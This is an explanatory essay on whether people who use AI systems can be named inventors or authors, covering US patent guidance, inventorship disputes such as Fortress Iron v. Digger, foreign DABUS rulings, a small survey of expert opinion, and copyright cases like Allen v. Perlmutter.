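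The redesigned transaxle should pass on either reading, since the engineers worked out the arrangement and the clip themselves. The aluminium casing is less certain than it was, because Puerto5 suggested the aluminium, and Rich and Borella warn that people who used AI may need to show that they conceived "each and every claim element themselves". A court would probably not object when the material is so ordinary, but it might if Puerto5 had proposed an unusual alloy and the casing cracked without it.

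The US patent office's guidance does not bind judges, and they have yet to rule on its approach, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (November 2026), a news report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody. The firm expects defendants in patent suits to argue more often that an invention had no human inventor. It also reads a recent decision, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, as a sign that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate the entire patent, including claims that people did invent.

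The alert also suggests what a sufficient prompt might look like. Asking an AI system to find every possible therapy in a set of cancer gene data would be too general, and the person would need to add some creative selection or testing afterwards. It would be better to give the system particular patients' genetic data and tell it to find genes that meet stated conditions. This advice is sensible but may be optimistic, because someone who specifies the conditions still doesn't know which gene will meet them, and courts have long treated a plan for finding an answer as less than the answer itself. A detailed prompt could easily have been a significant contribution under the 2024 guidance, but it is harder to see as a complete idea unless its details already amount to the design.

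### Forming an idea or receiving one

Mondaq's *When AI Generates the Idea* describes a business scenario in which an AI system finds a technical relationship that people had overlooked, proposes a new architecture, predicts its performance and recommends wording for the patent claims. An engineer reviews the proposal, sees its value and tells her team to build it. The article says she may still be the inventor under current law, because she identified the problem, evaluated the solution and directed further development.

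Identifying a problem, directing the work and evaluating a solution are weak reasons to call someone an inventor. VerHoef identified the problem with his dog's harness and directed all the work on it, but the figure-eight strap still wasn't his idea. Evaluating a solution is close to what Ruth and Morgan did when they reviewed the first transaxle.

Barnes & Thornburg's *USPTO Director Revamps Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* offers a better argument, based on the office's own wording. The law firm reads that wording to mean that a person who independently understands the invention and can describe it with particularity "has effectively conceived of it", even if the AI system first assembled the pieces. The argument has some merit. Courts have never required an inventor to reach her idea in any particular way. They also accept accidental inventions, as long as the inventor recognises what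 she has made. A chemist who makes a new glue by mistake can conceive it at the moment she realises what she has. One could say that Ruth, too, comes across something useful and recognises it.

The comparison with accidents is limited, however, because the chemist has to work out what is in the flask. Ruth has very little left to work out, since Puerto5's output comes with a schematic and a description. An engineer who found a promising shape in an unlabelled mass of simulation results would be closer to the chemist.

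The opposite view, that Ruth only receives the idea, is supported mainly by disputes between humans. VerHoef must have understood the strap when his vet described it, since he then made one, but the court still held that the idea was hers. The 2024 guidance cited another decision, *Solvay v. Honeywell*, for the rule that a person does not conceive an invention by taking it from someone else and appreciating what it is. If full understanding were enough, anyone who fully understood a patent would have conceived the invention in it.

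In these cases another person had a better claim, whereas nobody else invented the transaxle. A defender of Barnes & Thornburg's reading could point to that difference, but conception concerns what happened in Ruth's mind, which would have been the same if the drawing had come from a colleague. It is also not absurd for an invention to have no inventor, since the office reached that result for the first transaxle. Thaler's case is a further difficulty for this reading. He presumably understood his container well enough to apply for a patent on it, but neither the office nor the judges suggested that this made him its inventor, although nobody had argued that it did.

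The receiving view therefore fits the existing decisions better, and a court that follows them would probably refuse Ruth a patent on the first transaxle. Sterne Kessler's *When AI Is the Inventor, the Patent Problem Starts Before Filing* bases its advice on this assumption. The firm writes that if no human conceived a claimed mutation, there is no lawful inventor, and naming somebody anyway creates a second defect. If the applicant knew the name was false, the patent could be unenforceable as well as invalid.

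Other advisers mix the two views. AIPPI's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* recommends that every feature in a claim match a human's "cognitive contribution". It warns against claiming unexplained AI output, optimised structures that no human inventor understood, or the AI system's autonomous design decisions. Ruth could address the first two concerns by studying the drawing for an afternoon, but that would not make the machine's decision to split the casing vertically her own.

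### How far the comparison with tools goes

Calling AI a tool explains why Puerto5 isn't an inventor, but it doesn't show that Ruth is one. The USPTO supports the comparison with decisions that let inventors "use the services, ideas, and aid of others", including an 1853 ruling that Samuel Morse could draw on books and on conversations with experts. However, in Hess, which the USPTO also cites, the helper had only explained an existing product. In VerHoef, a vet who supplied an essential feature counted as an inventor. These decisions would let Ruth use Puerto5's suggestion of aluminium, but they give much less support for using its design for the whole transaxle.

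Laboratory equipment is also an imperfect comparison, because a microscope does not propose experiments, while AI systems may "generate ideas", according to the guidance itself.

The comparison does have a practical advantage, because examiners can ignore the machine and ask only what the person conceived, instead of ranking the two contributions. This is harmless under a strict view of conception, since a user whose tool did everything conceived nothing. But under the looser view, whatever the tool produces becomes the user's idea once she has read it carefully.

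Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026), a summary of an August 2026 law review article, urges Congress to stop treating AI as just another laboratory tool. The article argues that the owner of an invention should be able to apply for a patent without naming an inventor. It rejects the simpler remedy of shielding patents from challenges over AI's role, because that would encourage people to overstate their contributions. Present law already creates some incentive to do this, since an applicant whose AI system did everything can get a patent only by naming a human as the inventor.

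The proposal would remove that temptation, but it would also give up the requirement of human invention. In 2024 the office defended the requirement by saying that patents exist to reward human ingenuity. IPKat argued instead that once purely AI-derived inventions become normal in a field, few are likely to justify a monopoly. It also argued that any valuable AI-assisted invention would probably involve a significant human contribution, because the most capable systems needed a purpose-built design, creative prompting and human work on the output. That was a fair description of 2024, but it is less safe to assume this of an agent that can draft, test and revise a design for hours.

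### Europe, Britain, Germany and Japan

Thaler filed similar applications around the world, and nearly all of them failed because they named no human inventor. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) records that the European, British and Chinese offices all required a natural person. An Australian court accepted DABUS in 2021 and reversed itself the next year. South Africa granted a patent that names DABUS, but it is of little use for seeking American protection, because the USPTO will not grant an earlier filing date based on a foreign application that lists an AI system as sole inventor. Singh, Sareen and Joshi (2026), in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, find that India also requires a human inventor.

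This agreement is only that an applicant may not name an AI as the inventor. Countries differ more over what a person must have done to be named as one.

The European Patent Office checks that the applicant has designated a natural person as inventor and supplied details such as a name, a country and a signature, but it does not verify that this person invented anything (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026, *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*). An applicant could name someone who contributed nothing, and the office would have no reason to object. Anyone who disputed the designation would have to bring separate proceedings.

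In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023, holding that DABUS could not be an inventor and that owning DABUS gave him no right to a patent on its output. The court added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. It did not have to decide how much he would have needed to do to qualify as the "actual deviser".

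Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced a similar situation in June 2024. It too ruled that only a natural person can be an inventor, but it accepted an alternative version of Thaler's form, which named him as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The court held that an applicant can and must name a human even when an AI system found the solution, and that the extra words about DABUS had no legal effect and were no reason to refuse the application.

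Daria Kim, a patent scholar at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, has criticised the ruling for accepting, in effect, any human. She seems right about what an applicant can now put on a German form. Causing a program to run is about the least a person can contribute, and it would not have been enough under the 2024 American guidance. The ruling is narrow, though, because the German office does not check whether the named person is the true inventor. A court deciding who owned the container could still ask whether Thaler had contributed creatively to it.

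Japanese courts have also refused to recognise DABUS, most recently the Intellectual Property High Court in January 2025. Unlike the United States, Japan looks for a contribution in the inventive ideas in the description and drawings as well as the claims, according to Shchetynin and colleagues. This could help someone whose own work appears in the description while the claims cover what the machine designed.

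Shchetynin and colleagues regard the shortage of court decisions as the main obstacle, and propose that companies, universities and governments deliberately bring a set of test cases about AI-assisted inventions. Otherwise, rulings may come slowly, because applicants in most countries do not have to say how they made an invention, and an AI system left off a patent cannot sue to be added as a human colleague can.

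## Can anyone tell in practice who conceived an AI-assisted invention?

A human colleague left off a patent has good reasons to complain. By default, each joint inventor owns a share of the whole patent and can use the invention without paying the others. Even someone who has signed those rights away may be able to sue. *Patent Invalidity Due to Incorrect Inventorship*, a guide from the law firm Baker Botts, cites a 2015 decision that let a man sue Seagate because being left off could have hurt his reputation and job prospects.

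If an AI system supplied the key idea, nobody on the project has the same reason to speak up, and the patent office is unlikely to find out by itself. As Shchetynin and colleagues explain, patent offices in most countries treat the people named on the application as the inventors until somebody proves otherwise, and examiners have little to check the names against.

The patent office may not check who conceived an invention even when the applicant fully discloses the use of AI. In November 2024 Henry Perritt, a law professor, asked ChatGPT to design an AI system that would search for products infringing a patent. He drafted the entire description with AI and sent it to the USPTO with a declaration of how he had used AI. In March 2025 the USPTO issued a final rejection on the grounds that the invention was obvious and not the kind of thing a patent can cover, but the rejection included no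 objection to Perritt as the inventor. Shchetynin and colleagues suggest that his contribution may have been sufficient, or that the office was already rethinking its guidance. The examiner may also have left inventorship aside because the other two grounds were easier to establish.

That leaves competitors accused of infringement, who can demand documents and testimony from the people who made the invention. They can do this only for patents that someone thinks are worth a lawsuit.

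### A railing with a missing inventor

US courts presume that an issued patent is valid and names the right inventors, so a challenger must meet the high standard of clear and convincing evidence. The most important recent decision on what happens when a patent lists its inventors incorrectly is *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a case unrelated to AI that the Federal Circuit decided on 2 April 2026.

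The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Order* (2024) sets out the facts. In 2013 Matthew Sherstad, who owned the fencing company Fortress, thought of selling a railing made of vertical cables as a preassembled panel. His employee Kevin Burt sketched a design, but in the prototype the cables turned when someone tightened them. Burt raised the problem with the Chinese firm that managed quality control for Fortress. An employee of that firm, Hua-Ping Huang, suggested square openings and square swages (the metal fittings on the ends of the cables) to stop the turning. His colleague Alfonso Lin suggested ways to strengthen the structure. Fortress used both men's ideas, but its two patents named only Sherstad and Burt.

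Fortress sued Digger for infringement in 2021. During the lawsuit, Digger identified what Huang and Lin had contributed, and Fortress agreed that both were inventors. Under US law, the patent office can add an omitted inventor if everyone involved applies, or a court can order the change "on notice and hearing of all parties concerned". Fortress added Lin through the patent office. But Huang had left his job in 2016 without a forwarding address, and nobody could find him. The district court held that it could not add Huang because he did not know about the case, and that the patents were therefore invalid.

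The Federal Circuit agreed, and IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) quotes its reasoning. Fortress argued that Huang was not a "party concerned", because being named could only benefit him. The court replied that the statute does not limit the phrase to people with an economic interest at risk, and that nobody knew whether Huang would benefit. From the rule that an inventorship error does not invalidate a patent "if it can be corrected", the court inferred that an error that can't be corrected does invalidate it. Fortress also argued that naming one true inventor should be enough, since the Patent Act offers patents to "whoever" invents something. The court answered that "'Whoever' does not mean less than all."

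Fortress asked for a rehearing. In *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc*, its lawyers, Storm and May (2026), argued that the court had invented a right not to be named, which would give every contributor a "kill switch" over the patent. For example, an engineer who moved to a competitor could demand that the court remove her name. This seems exaggerated. The ruling entitles Huang to notice and a chance to speak, and a judge who heard him could presumably still add his name if the evidence showed he was an inventor. By 10 June the court had refused a rehearing, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Recent En Banc Activity* (2026). Fortress had meanwhile found Huang and asked the patent office to add him, and those requests were still pending in early May.

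Nobody in this case disputed who had conceived what. Fortress conceded that Huang was an inventor, so Digger no longer had a difficult fact to prove.

### If the missing contributor is an AI system

Lawyers soon applied the ruling to AI. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) describes a hypothetical lawsuit in which documents reveal that an AI system conceived an entire claim. Fortress could have saved its patents by finding Huang in time, but in this case no lawful inventor could replace the people named. The firm advises companies accused of infringement to seek evidence about the use of AI. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* warns people who want ChatGPT credited as an inventor that their argument could backfire. If ChatGPT were a joint inventor, every patent that omitted it would contain an error, and Thaler's case would prevent anyone from correcting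 it.

Crowell & Moring's conclusion is probably right, but it hardly depends on *Fortress Iron*. If no human conceived a claim, the patent is at risk of being invalidated regardless of how many people its owner can locate.

Cases in which a person and an AI each supply part of an invention are harder. Suppose Burt had typed his problem into a chatbot and it had proposed the square swages, while he and Sherstad still thought of the rest of the panel. Under *Fortress Iron*, a patent must name all its inventors, but US law counts only humans as inventors, so the list would be complete without the chatbot. Digger would have had to argue that the two men had the complete invention in mind only because they had read the chatbot's proposal. The 2025 guidance leaves open whether that argument would succeed, and *Fortress Iron* doesn't settle it because the missing inventor in that case was a person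 who couldn't be located.

Digger would also have had to prove that the chatbot came up with the swages. This could be easier than proving what Huang said in 2013, because a saved chat preserves the exact words. If nobody saved the chat, there may be no other witness to what the chatbot said. IPWatchdog's September 2026 article *Correcting the Uncorrectable* points out that when a record is too thin to show who conceived an invention, a challenger can't use it to prove that the named inventor didn't. The burden of proof therefore partly protects companies that keep poor records.

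The protection has limits. Inventors have to testify, and Fortress conceded its mistake only during the lawsuit. According to the article, the presumption doesn't help an owner whose prospective licensee wants to know who invented what. It also doesn't help in a derivation proceeding, where the patent office decides whether one applicant took an invention from another.

IPWatchdog's *The Inventorship Squeeze* (2026) discusses *Fortress Iron* alongside a Massachusetts decision, *Inline Plastics v. Lacerta*, on the separate penalty for deliberately misstating inventorship. *Correcting the Uncorrectable* treats that penalty as a smaller worry, because the challenger must show a specific intent to deceive and poor records are not evidence of such intent.

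### What prompts and outputs prove

AI-assisted work often leaves more written records than a conversation in a factory, but according to *Correcting the Uncorrectable*, most of these records prove little about conception. Its example of a prompt, "propose a mechanism that resists rotation during installation", is close to what Burt asked the Chinese firm. The prompt states only a goal, even if the log records exactly who wrote it and when. The output shows that a system produced something and that a person interacted with it, but not that the person ever had the invention in mind.

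This understates the value of some prompts as evidence. If Burt had typed "draw the panel with square swages in square holes, so that the cables can't turn", the log would be excellent evidence that he had the idea before the machine replied. A complete log shows whether each feature of a claim first appeared in the person's prompts or the machine's replies, and courts rarely have such a record of a conversation between two people.

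Logs are rarely complete in this sense, though. Burt might have heard about square swages over lunch. He might also have got the idea from one chatbot, typed it into another as his own instruction and kept only the second log. That log would show a detailed human prompt and a chatbot following it, and a judge could not easily tell that anything was missing.

### Reasons for rejecting the alternatives

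An IPWatchdog article expects the designs an engineer rejected to provide better evidence. It argues that if she can explain why one design works and the others don't, she has in substance described the invention as precisely as the law requires. Companies tend to keep only the chosen design, so they lose the evidence of her judgement. The article recommends keeping the rejected designs and the reasons for rejecting them.

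How much this proves depends on the reasons. Suppose an AI system offers Burt six ways to stop the cables from turning, and he chooses a square fitting. He writes that it needs no extra part, while a small screw would work loose in the wind and glue would prevent anyone from tightening the cable later. He clearly understands how the joint works. If he writes only that the other five cost more, he has shown that he can compare prices, but not that he understands the joint.

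Good reasons also don't show where the idea came from. Burt could have given the same explanation after listening to Huang, and Huang would still have been an inventor. Under the AZT ruling, a person can also conceive an invention without good reasons to write down. A file of rejected alternatives would therefore mainly help an owner whose judge accepts that fully understanding a machine's design amounts to conceiving it. It would help more if the reasons had changed the design, for example if Burt had rejected all six options and used their flaws to work out a seventh.

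Reasons written afterwards are weaker evidence. Once a railing has sold well for five years, almost anyone at the company can explain why square swages were the right choice, and an honest engineer may remember a more careful decision than the one she made. The article therefore advises inventors to write their own statements at the time, rather than leave lawyers to assemble them later. It also tells them to say plainly what the AI system contributed, because a false claim to have worked unaided is worse than no statement. Inventors now have less reason to keep such records. Jonas McDavit, commenting under the article, noted that the right to a US patent no longer depends on who conceived the invention first, and wondered whether the race to file first would make applicants sloppier and less candid.

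Dating the notes is no safeguard if the AI system wrote the reasons in them. An agent can propose six designs, recommend one and explain what is wrong with the other five within a minute. If Burt pastes that explanation into his notes, the record is prompt, detailed and technically sound, but it doesn't show what Burt understood. Some reasons are harder to get from an AI system. For example, Burt might have rejected the design it recommended because he knew that a particular factory couldn't cut the part, which he had never told the system. Lawyers can also question him under oath, although by then he will have had years to study his own patent. Rejected alternatives are still better evidence than prompts or outputs, but only if somebody can establish who rejected them.

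### Twenty-three people and six inventions

Good records would not help much if the people reading them disagreed about what counts as conception. Shchetynin and colleagues tested for such disagreement on a small scale in August 2024. They described six AI-assisted inventions to 23 people, told them to assume each was otherwise patentable, and asked whether the human researcher met the legal criteria to be named as inventor. Eleven respondents were experienced patent professionals or professors, seven were students of intellectual property, and five had little or no knowledge of it.

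The inventions came in pairs, the second with some extra human input. For the first pair, the researcher asked ChatGPT to write patent claims for a bicycle "that folds as compactly as possible", then told it to use a single frame with a folding fork and folding chainstays (the bars that hold the rear wheel).

The second pair was about an air purifier that someone had already patented. The researcher picked five features to vary, such as the shape of the filter, and listed options or a range for each. An AI tool simulated the combinations. In this imaginary case, the best combination had a honeycomb filter and a gap of 4 mm, and worked 10% better than the original. The researcher then noticed that with one fan instead of two, it would still work 8% better than the original and use less energy.

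For the third pair, the researcher gave ChatGPT a claim from an Apple patent on touchscreen gestures and asked for an improved version that would not infringe it. In the follow-up prompt, the researcher mostly asked for looser wording.

| Invention | The person's part | Accepted as inventor | Neutral | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bicycle | Stated the goal | 4 (17%) | 3 | 16 |
| 2. Bicycle, revised | Asked for one frame and two folding parts | 7 (30%) | 8 | 8 |
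| 3. Air purifier | Chose the features and ranges to simulate | 15 (65%) | 5 | 3 |
| 4. Air purifier, one fan | Also picked a result on other grounds | 15 (65%) | 5 | 3 |
| 5. Touchscreen gestures | Asked for an improvement | 8 (35%) | 5 | 10 |
| 6. Gestures, revised | Asked for looser wording | 10 (43%) | 4 | 9 |

The clearest result is the difference between the first bicycle and the air purifier. The same 23 people judged both, and almost four times as many accepted the person who had set up a simulation as accepted the person who had typed what they wanted. Several respondents compared the simulation to any other software, or to a technician running experiments that someone else had planned. One noted that the researcher had thought of the honeycomb himself and that the machine had only calculated how well it worked. This argument works well for the honeycomb but less well for the 4 mm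 gap, because the researcher had only told the tool to try everything from 0 to 100 mm.

Shchetynin and colleagues also conclude that an additional human step produces greater consensus that the person is an inventor, but their data hardly support this. With the extra step, the number of respondents who considered the person an inventor rose by three for the bicycle and two for the gestures. It did not rise for the air purifier, although support there became stronger. With only 23 respondents, changes of two or three people could easily be chance. The extra bicycle prompts also reduced agreement, turning a clear no into an almost even three-way split.

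For the second, fifth and sixth inventions, the people who took a side split almost evenly. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. With the five possible answers grouped into the table's three columns, kappa for this survey is about 0.07.

Inexperience doesn't explain all of this. One experienced respondent thought the user had supplied the solution for the second bicycle and ChatGPT had only filled in obvious details. Another thought the user had only slightly changed a claim ChatGPT had written. On the last invention, one expert thought the person had arguably contributed to its conception, a second thought the person had made minor clarifications, and a third said the person had influenced only the patent's wording.

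The survey was too small, and too loosely recruited, to show how often patent examiners would disagree. An appendix to the paper describes the sample as representative, but the main text more sensibly treats it as a proof of concept. Respondents also weren't told which country's law to apply, had no guidance to follow, and couldn't discuss the cases. Trained examiners applying a single rule would probably agree more often. The survey does show that informed people can reach opposite conclusions from the same short, complete and undisputed account of what a person did, whereas a court would usually have a longer and less reliable account.

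### Test applications and a scale from 0 to 1

The survey was a trial run for the test cases that Shchetynin and colleagues propose. Volunteers would create inventions with different amounts of human input and check that each was otherwise patentable. They would then apply for patents in several countries, describing in each application what the person and the AI system had done. If an office refused an application, they would appeal, as far as a supreme court if necessary. Over some years, the decisions would show how much human input is enough.

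In the strict version of the plan, each invention gets a number from 0, for no human contribution, to 1, for no AI contribution. The authors assume that a patent office will refuse every application below some point on this scale and accept every one above it, so a series of filings would locate the threshold. They acknowledge that the test would need repeating for each field of technology. A broader version varies the field and the way people use AI, so its results cover a wider range but are less precise. The authors recommend combining the two versions.

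The filings might not produce many rulings. The European Patent Office checks only that the form names a human, so it would probably not refuse any of the applications over inventorship. Perritt's application, which was close to what the authors have in mind, was refused on other grounds, without any ruling on inventorship. If an office accepts the human as inventor, the applicant has nothing to appeal, and no court will consider the question unless a competitor challenges the patent. The plan would work best where an office refuses an application explicitly because no human invented it.

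A deeper problem with the scale is that it includes no method for working out an invention's number. Inventions with more human contribution must get higher numbers, so anyone using the scale must already know how to rank them. The scale also defines the AI system's share as whatever is left after subtracting the human's. This makes sense for hours of work or lines of code, but often not for ideas. The final railing needed both Burt's panel and Huang's square swages, so there is no meaningful fraction of it that was Huang's, just as there is no fraction of a rectangle's area that comes from its width.

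Contributions also differ in kind. The researcher with the air purifier chose what to test, while the one with the touchscreen gestures adjusted the wording of a claim. Most respondents didn't seem to treat these as different amounts of the same thing. Even a correct number for how much someone contributed would not settle the legal question. VerHoef, for example, did nearly all the work on his dog's harness but did not think of the strap.

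Ranking is more plausible within a single invention. One could start with the request for a compact bicycle and add one human instruction at a time, until the person has specified the whole bicycle and ChatGPT only types it up. Most people would agree on the order of those steps, even if they disagreed about where the inventor first appears. Patent offices could publish such a series as worked examples. Shchetynin and colleagues recommend that the offices issue many more examples covering different fields and uses of AI, and suggest that a specialist body could judge the test cases instead of a patent office. This would in effect be a larger survey. It would create no case law, but it would be cheaper than years of appeals and could show whether trained assessors draw the line in the same place.

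## Does copyright's test of human control work better?

Patent offices have published few decisions on AI-assisted inventions, but the US Copyright Office has registered thousands of works made with AI. Copyright lets the author of a text, picture, piece of music or program stop other people from copying it. It protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. If the footbridge engineer draws her new joint, she can use copyright to stop a rival from copying the drawings, but she would need a patent to stop the rival from building the joint.

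Copyright requires an author to have determined how an idea was expressed, whereas patent law requires an inventor to have had the idea. In a dispute over a commissioned sculpture, US courts held that the sculptor was an author and that the organisation that thought of the work did not become one by giving detailed suggestions. Alycia Lamb, the vet who thought of the figure-eight strap for a dog harness, became an inventor through that single suggestion, but a similar suggestion to a sculptor would not have given her copyright.

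Authors can leave the physical work to others, but only if it involves no creative choices. In one case, a man assembled a set of maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them. He could be the author because the printer's job was "rote or mechanical transcription". Patent law lets inventors leave more to others, since an inventor's idea is complete even if the people who build it need all the ordinary skill of their trade.

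### Prompts, drawings and a comic book

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies these rules to three kinds of human contribution: prompts, human work that remains visible in the output, and the selection, arrangement or editing of outputs.

The report concludes that prompts alone do not give users enough control, at least with the technology generally available in January 2025. To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt was long, but it did not mention the cat's breed, colour, pose or expression, so Gemini supplied them. Gemini also did not follow some instructions and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. Some systems also rewrite a user's prompt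 before acting on it.

Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Copyright Office that someone who writes a sufficiently detailed prompt should count as the author of the output, provided it reflects their original conception. The Office accepts that prompts could one day be enough, if users gain so much control that the machine's part becomes mechanical. So the disagreement is partly about how well image generators follow instructions, which changes from year to year.

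The second kind of contribution is easier to see. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses growing out of it, then gave the drawing to an AI system and asked for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The output, *Rose Enigma*, kept the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. The Office registered the work, but the registration covers only the human drawing that was "clearly perceptible" in the output and separable from the rest, not the realistic skin and petals or the lighting.

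A man named Sahni had less success with a photograph he had an AI tool repaint in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, partly because his photograph was not clearly visible in it. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes the result as grounded in the photograph and reports that Sahni's side sued in May 2026. People can compare the two pictures and still disagree about how much of the photograph remains in the AI version.

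Kashtanova also made the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the best-known work registered for its arrangement of AI output. The artist wrote the text and generated the pictures with Midjourney, an image generator, using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office registered the book before it learned that the pictures were AI-generated, then replaced the registration with a narrower one. The new registration protects the text, the choice of images, and the arrangement of images and text on each page, but not the individual Midjourney images. Reprinting the book would therefore infringe the copyright, but putting one of the pictures on a poster without the text probably would not.

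### Thaler and Allen in court

Stephen Thaler, who had tried to patent inventions in the name of his program DABUS, also tried to register copyright in a picture by another program, the Creativity Machine. His application said the program had made the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court agreed, holding in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a human being must be the author "in the first instance". The judges pointed out that copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to an author's widow or children, which makes little sense for a machine.

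The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Reed Smith, *Supreme Court denies certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2026). The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* points out that this leaves open the harder question of how much human contribution is enough, because Thaler had said that no human was involved. His patent case left the same question open.

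*Allen v. Perlmutter* could help fill that gap. In 2022 Jason Allen won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with Midjourney. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney generated four images each time. He eventually picked one, asked for variations on it, chose one of those, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the result.

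The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the Office's side. Allen's application did not mention AI, and the Office found out only because the prize had made national news. He then refused to disclose his prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick. The Office offered to register his own changes if he gave up any claim to the underlying Midjourney image. He declined, the Office refused the registration, and he sued in 2024.

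Allen argues that the Office applied the wrong standard. He says that an artist need not make a work physically, and that the law has long protected pictures that depend partly on luck, such as photographs. The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The ruling may not settle how much prompting makes someone an author, because the judge could agree with the Office that Allen's refusal to limit his claim was enough reason to reject it. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, noted in March that neither the courts nor the two offices had drawn a clear line for copyright or patents.

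### Is choosing from hundreds of attempts a form of control?

Allen's case raises an objection to the Office's view of prompts. A user who keeps revising her prompt until the picture matches what she wanted seems to control the result, even if she can't predict what any single attempt will produce. A Christian publishers' association told the Office that she is like a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas until it looks right, while the Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared her to someone who keeps spinning a roulette wheel.

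The Office sides with the Guild. Copyright does not reward effort, so the number of prompts is irrelevant in itself. On this view, each new prompt only produces another result by chance, and accepting one is not a creative act. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, compares the user to a customer who walks into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset. Even if she finds exactly the picture she had in mind, she is not its author.

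Some arithmetic supports the Office's position on selection. Allen's 624 prompts produced at least 2,496 images. Picking one of them gives about as much information as answering eleven or twelve yes-or-no questions. A detailed picture involves far more choices, including the number of people, the colour of each dress and the position of the lights, none of which Allen claimed to have specified.

The comparison with dice is less convincing for revision, because revising a prompt changes the odds. Adding "seen from behind", for example, makes most of the earlier pictures unlikely to come up. If Allen studied each result and rewrote his prompt accordingly, he was steering the search, but only towards a kind of picture, and Midjourney still drew the whole picture afresh each time. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that a single prompt for a green ceramic owl-shaped pitcher produced twelve quite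 different pitchers.

The painter differs from Allen because her earlier dabs stay on the canvas. This suggests that a better test of control is whether a person can change one part of a work and keep the rest. One Midjourney tool lets users mark a region of an image and regenerate only that region, and the 2025 report says that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can give users control over individual elements. The Office's brief also sets aside newer models that can edit an image from plain English instructions. If a model reliably turned one dress green and left everything else alone, 624 instructions could determine most of a picture. The Office's answer therefore seems right about the tool Allen used in 2022, but it will be harder to defend for tools that allow this kind of editing.

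Another argument is that an artist can adopt an accident as her own. In 1951 a US court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could claim copyright in the resulting variation. The Copyright Office replies that the slip would still have come from the engraver's hand. Allen's lawyers conceded that choosing a shell on a beach may not make it yours.

### China and other countries

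In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court accepted an argument much like Allen's. A man had used more than 150 prompts to make a picture with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, and had then adjusted the result. The court held that his choices reflected his personal expression and that he was the author. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow the decision.

In later rulings, Chinese courts have been stricter about proof. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, in eastern China, rejected a claim to Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair. The claimant could not reproduce the pictures and had no original records of how they were made. The Beijing Internet Court itself turned down a claim to a picture of a cat pendant that year, because the claimant offered only a later re-enactment of the process. Both courts required claimants to show what they had done, without rejecting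 the idea that prompting can be authorship.

This is a sensible requirement, but being able to reproduce a picture doesn't show that the user decided what it would look like. Midjourney's users can get nearly the same picture again by reusing the prompt and fixing the seed, which is the image's random starting point. That would show only that the prompt and settings led to the picture. Records of successive changes would be more useful, because they show which features the user asked for and which she merely accepted.

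Other countries also weigh prompting differently. Japan's 2024 guidance lists the number of attempts as a factor, while the American office considers it irrelevant. South Korea's guidance is closer to the American position, with copyright covering only the parts a person has changed or a creative arrangement. In Britain, an older rule for computer-generated works with no human author treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for the work as its author. This comes close to rewarding a person for causing the work to exist, but when the British government reviewed the rule, it found no court decisions applying it to AI.

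### Comparing copyright with conception

Copyright's test is easier to check than conception because it concerns what a person put into the output rather than what she had in mind. The Copyright Office asked Allen for the image he had accepted from Midjourney and his finished edited version. An examiner can compare the two to see what he changed. Nobody can make the same comparison for Ruth, the engineer in the patent office's example who asked an AI system for a transaxle, because her case depends on what she was thinking before and after she read the design.

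The comparison depends on the earlier version being authentic, though. The Office receives about half a million applications a year and relies largely on what applicants tell it. It registered *Zarya* without knowing where the pictures came from, and might have done the same with Allen's picture if he had lost the competition. Applicants could also fake the earlier version by using an image generator to make a convincing pencil sketch and submitting it as their own drawing.

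Comparing versions is also harder when a person and an AI agent keep reworking each other's work. Mukherjee and Chang imagine an agent that is asked for a climate report and shifts its focus from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adapting to climate change. Suppose the user likes the new focus, rewrites half the report around it and asks the agent to revise her draft. Saved drafts would show who typed each sentence, but many sentences would depend on choices that both the user and the agent made.

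Copyright's test is also easier to satisfy with small edits. The Supreme Court has said that even a slight amount of creativity is enough, although correcting a few typing errors would not qualify, and the Copyright Office generally won't register an arrangement of only two or three elements. But the copyright covers only what the person added, so small edits get little protection. Someone who paints an elaborate hat onto a Midjourney portrait can hold copyright only in the hat.

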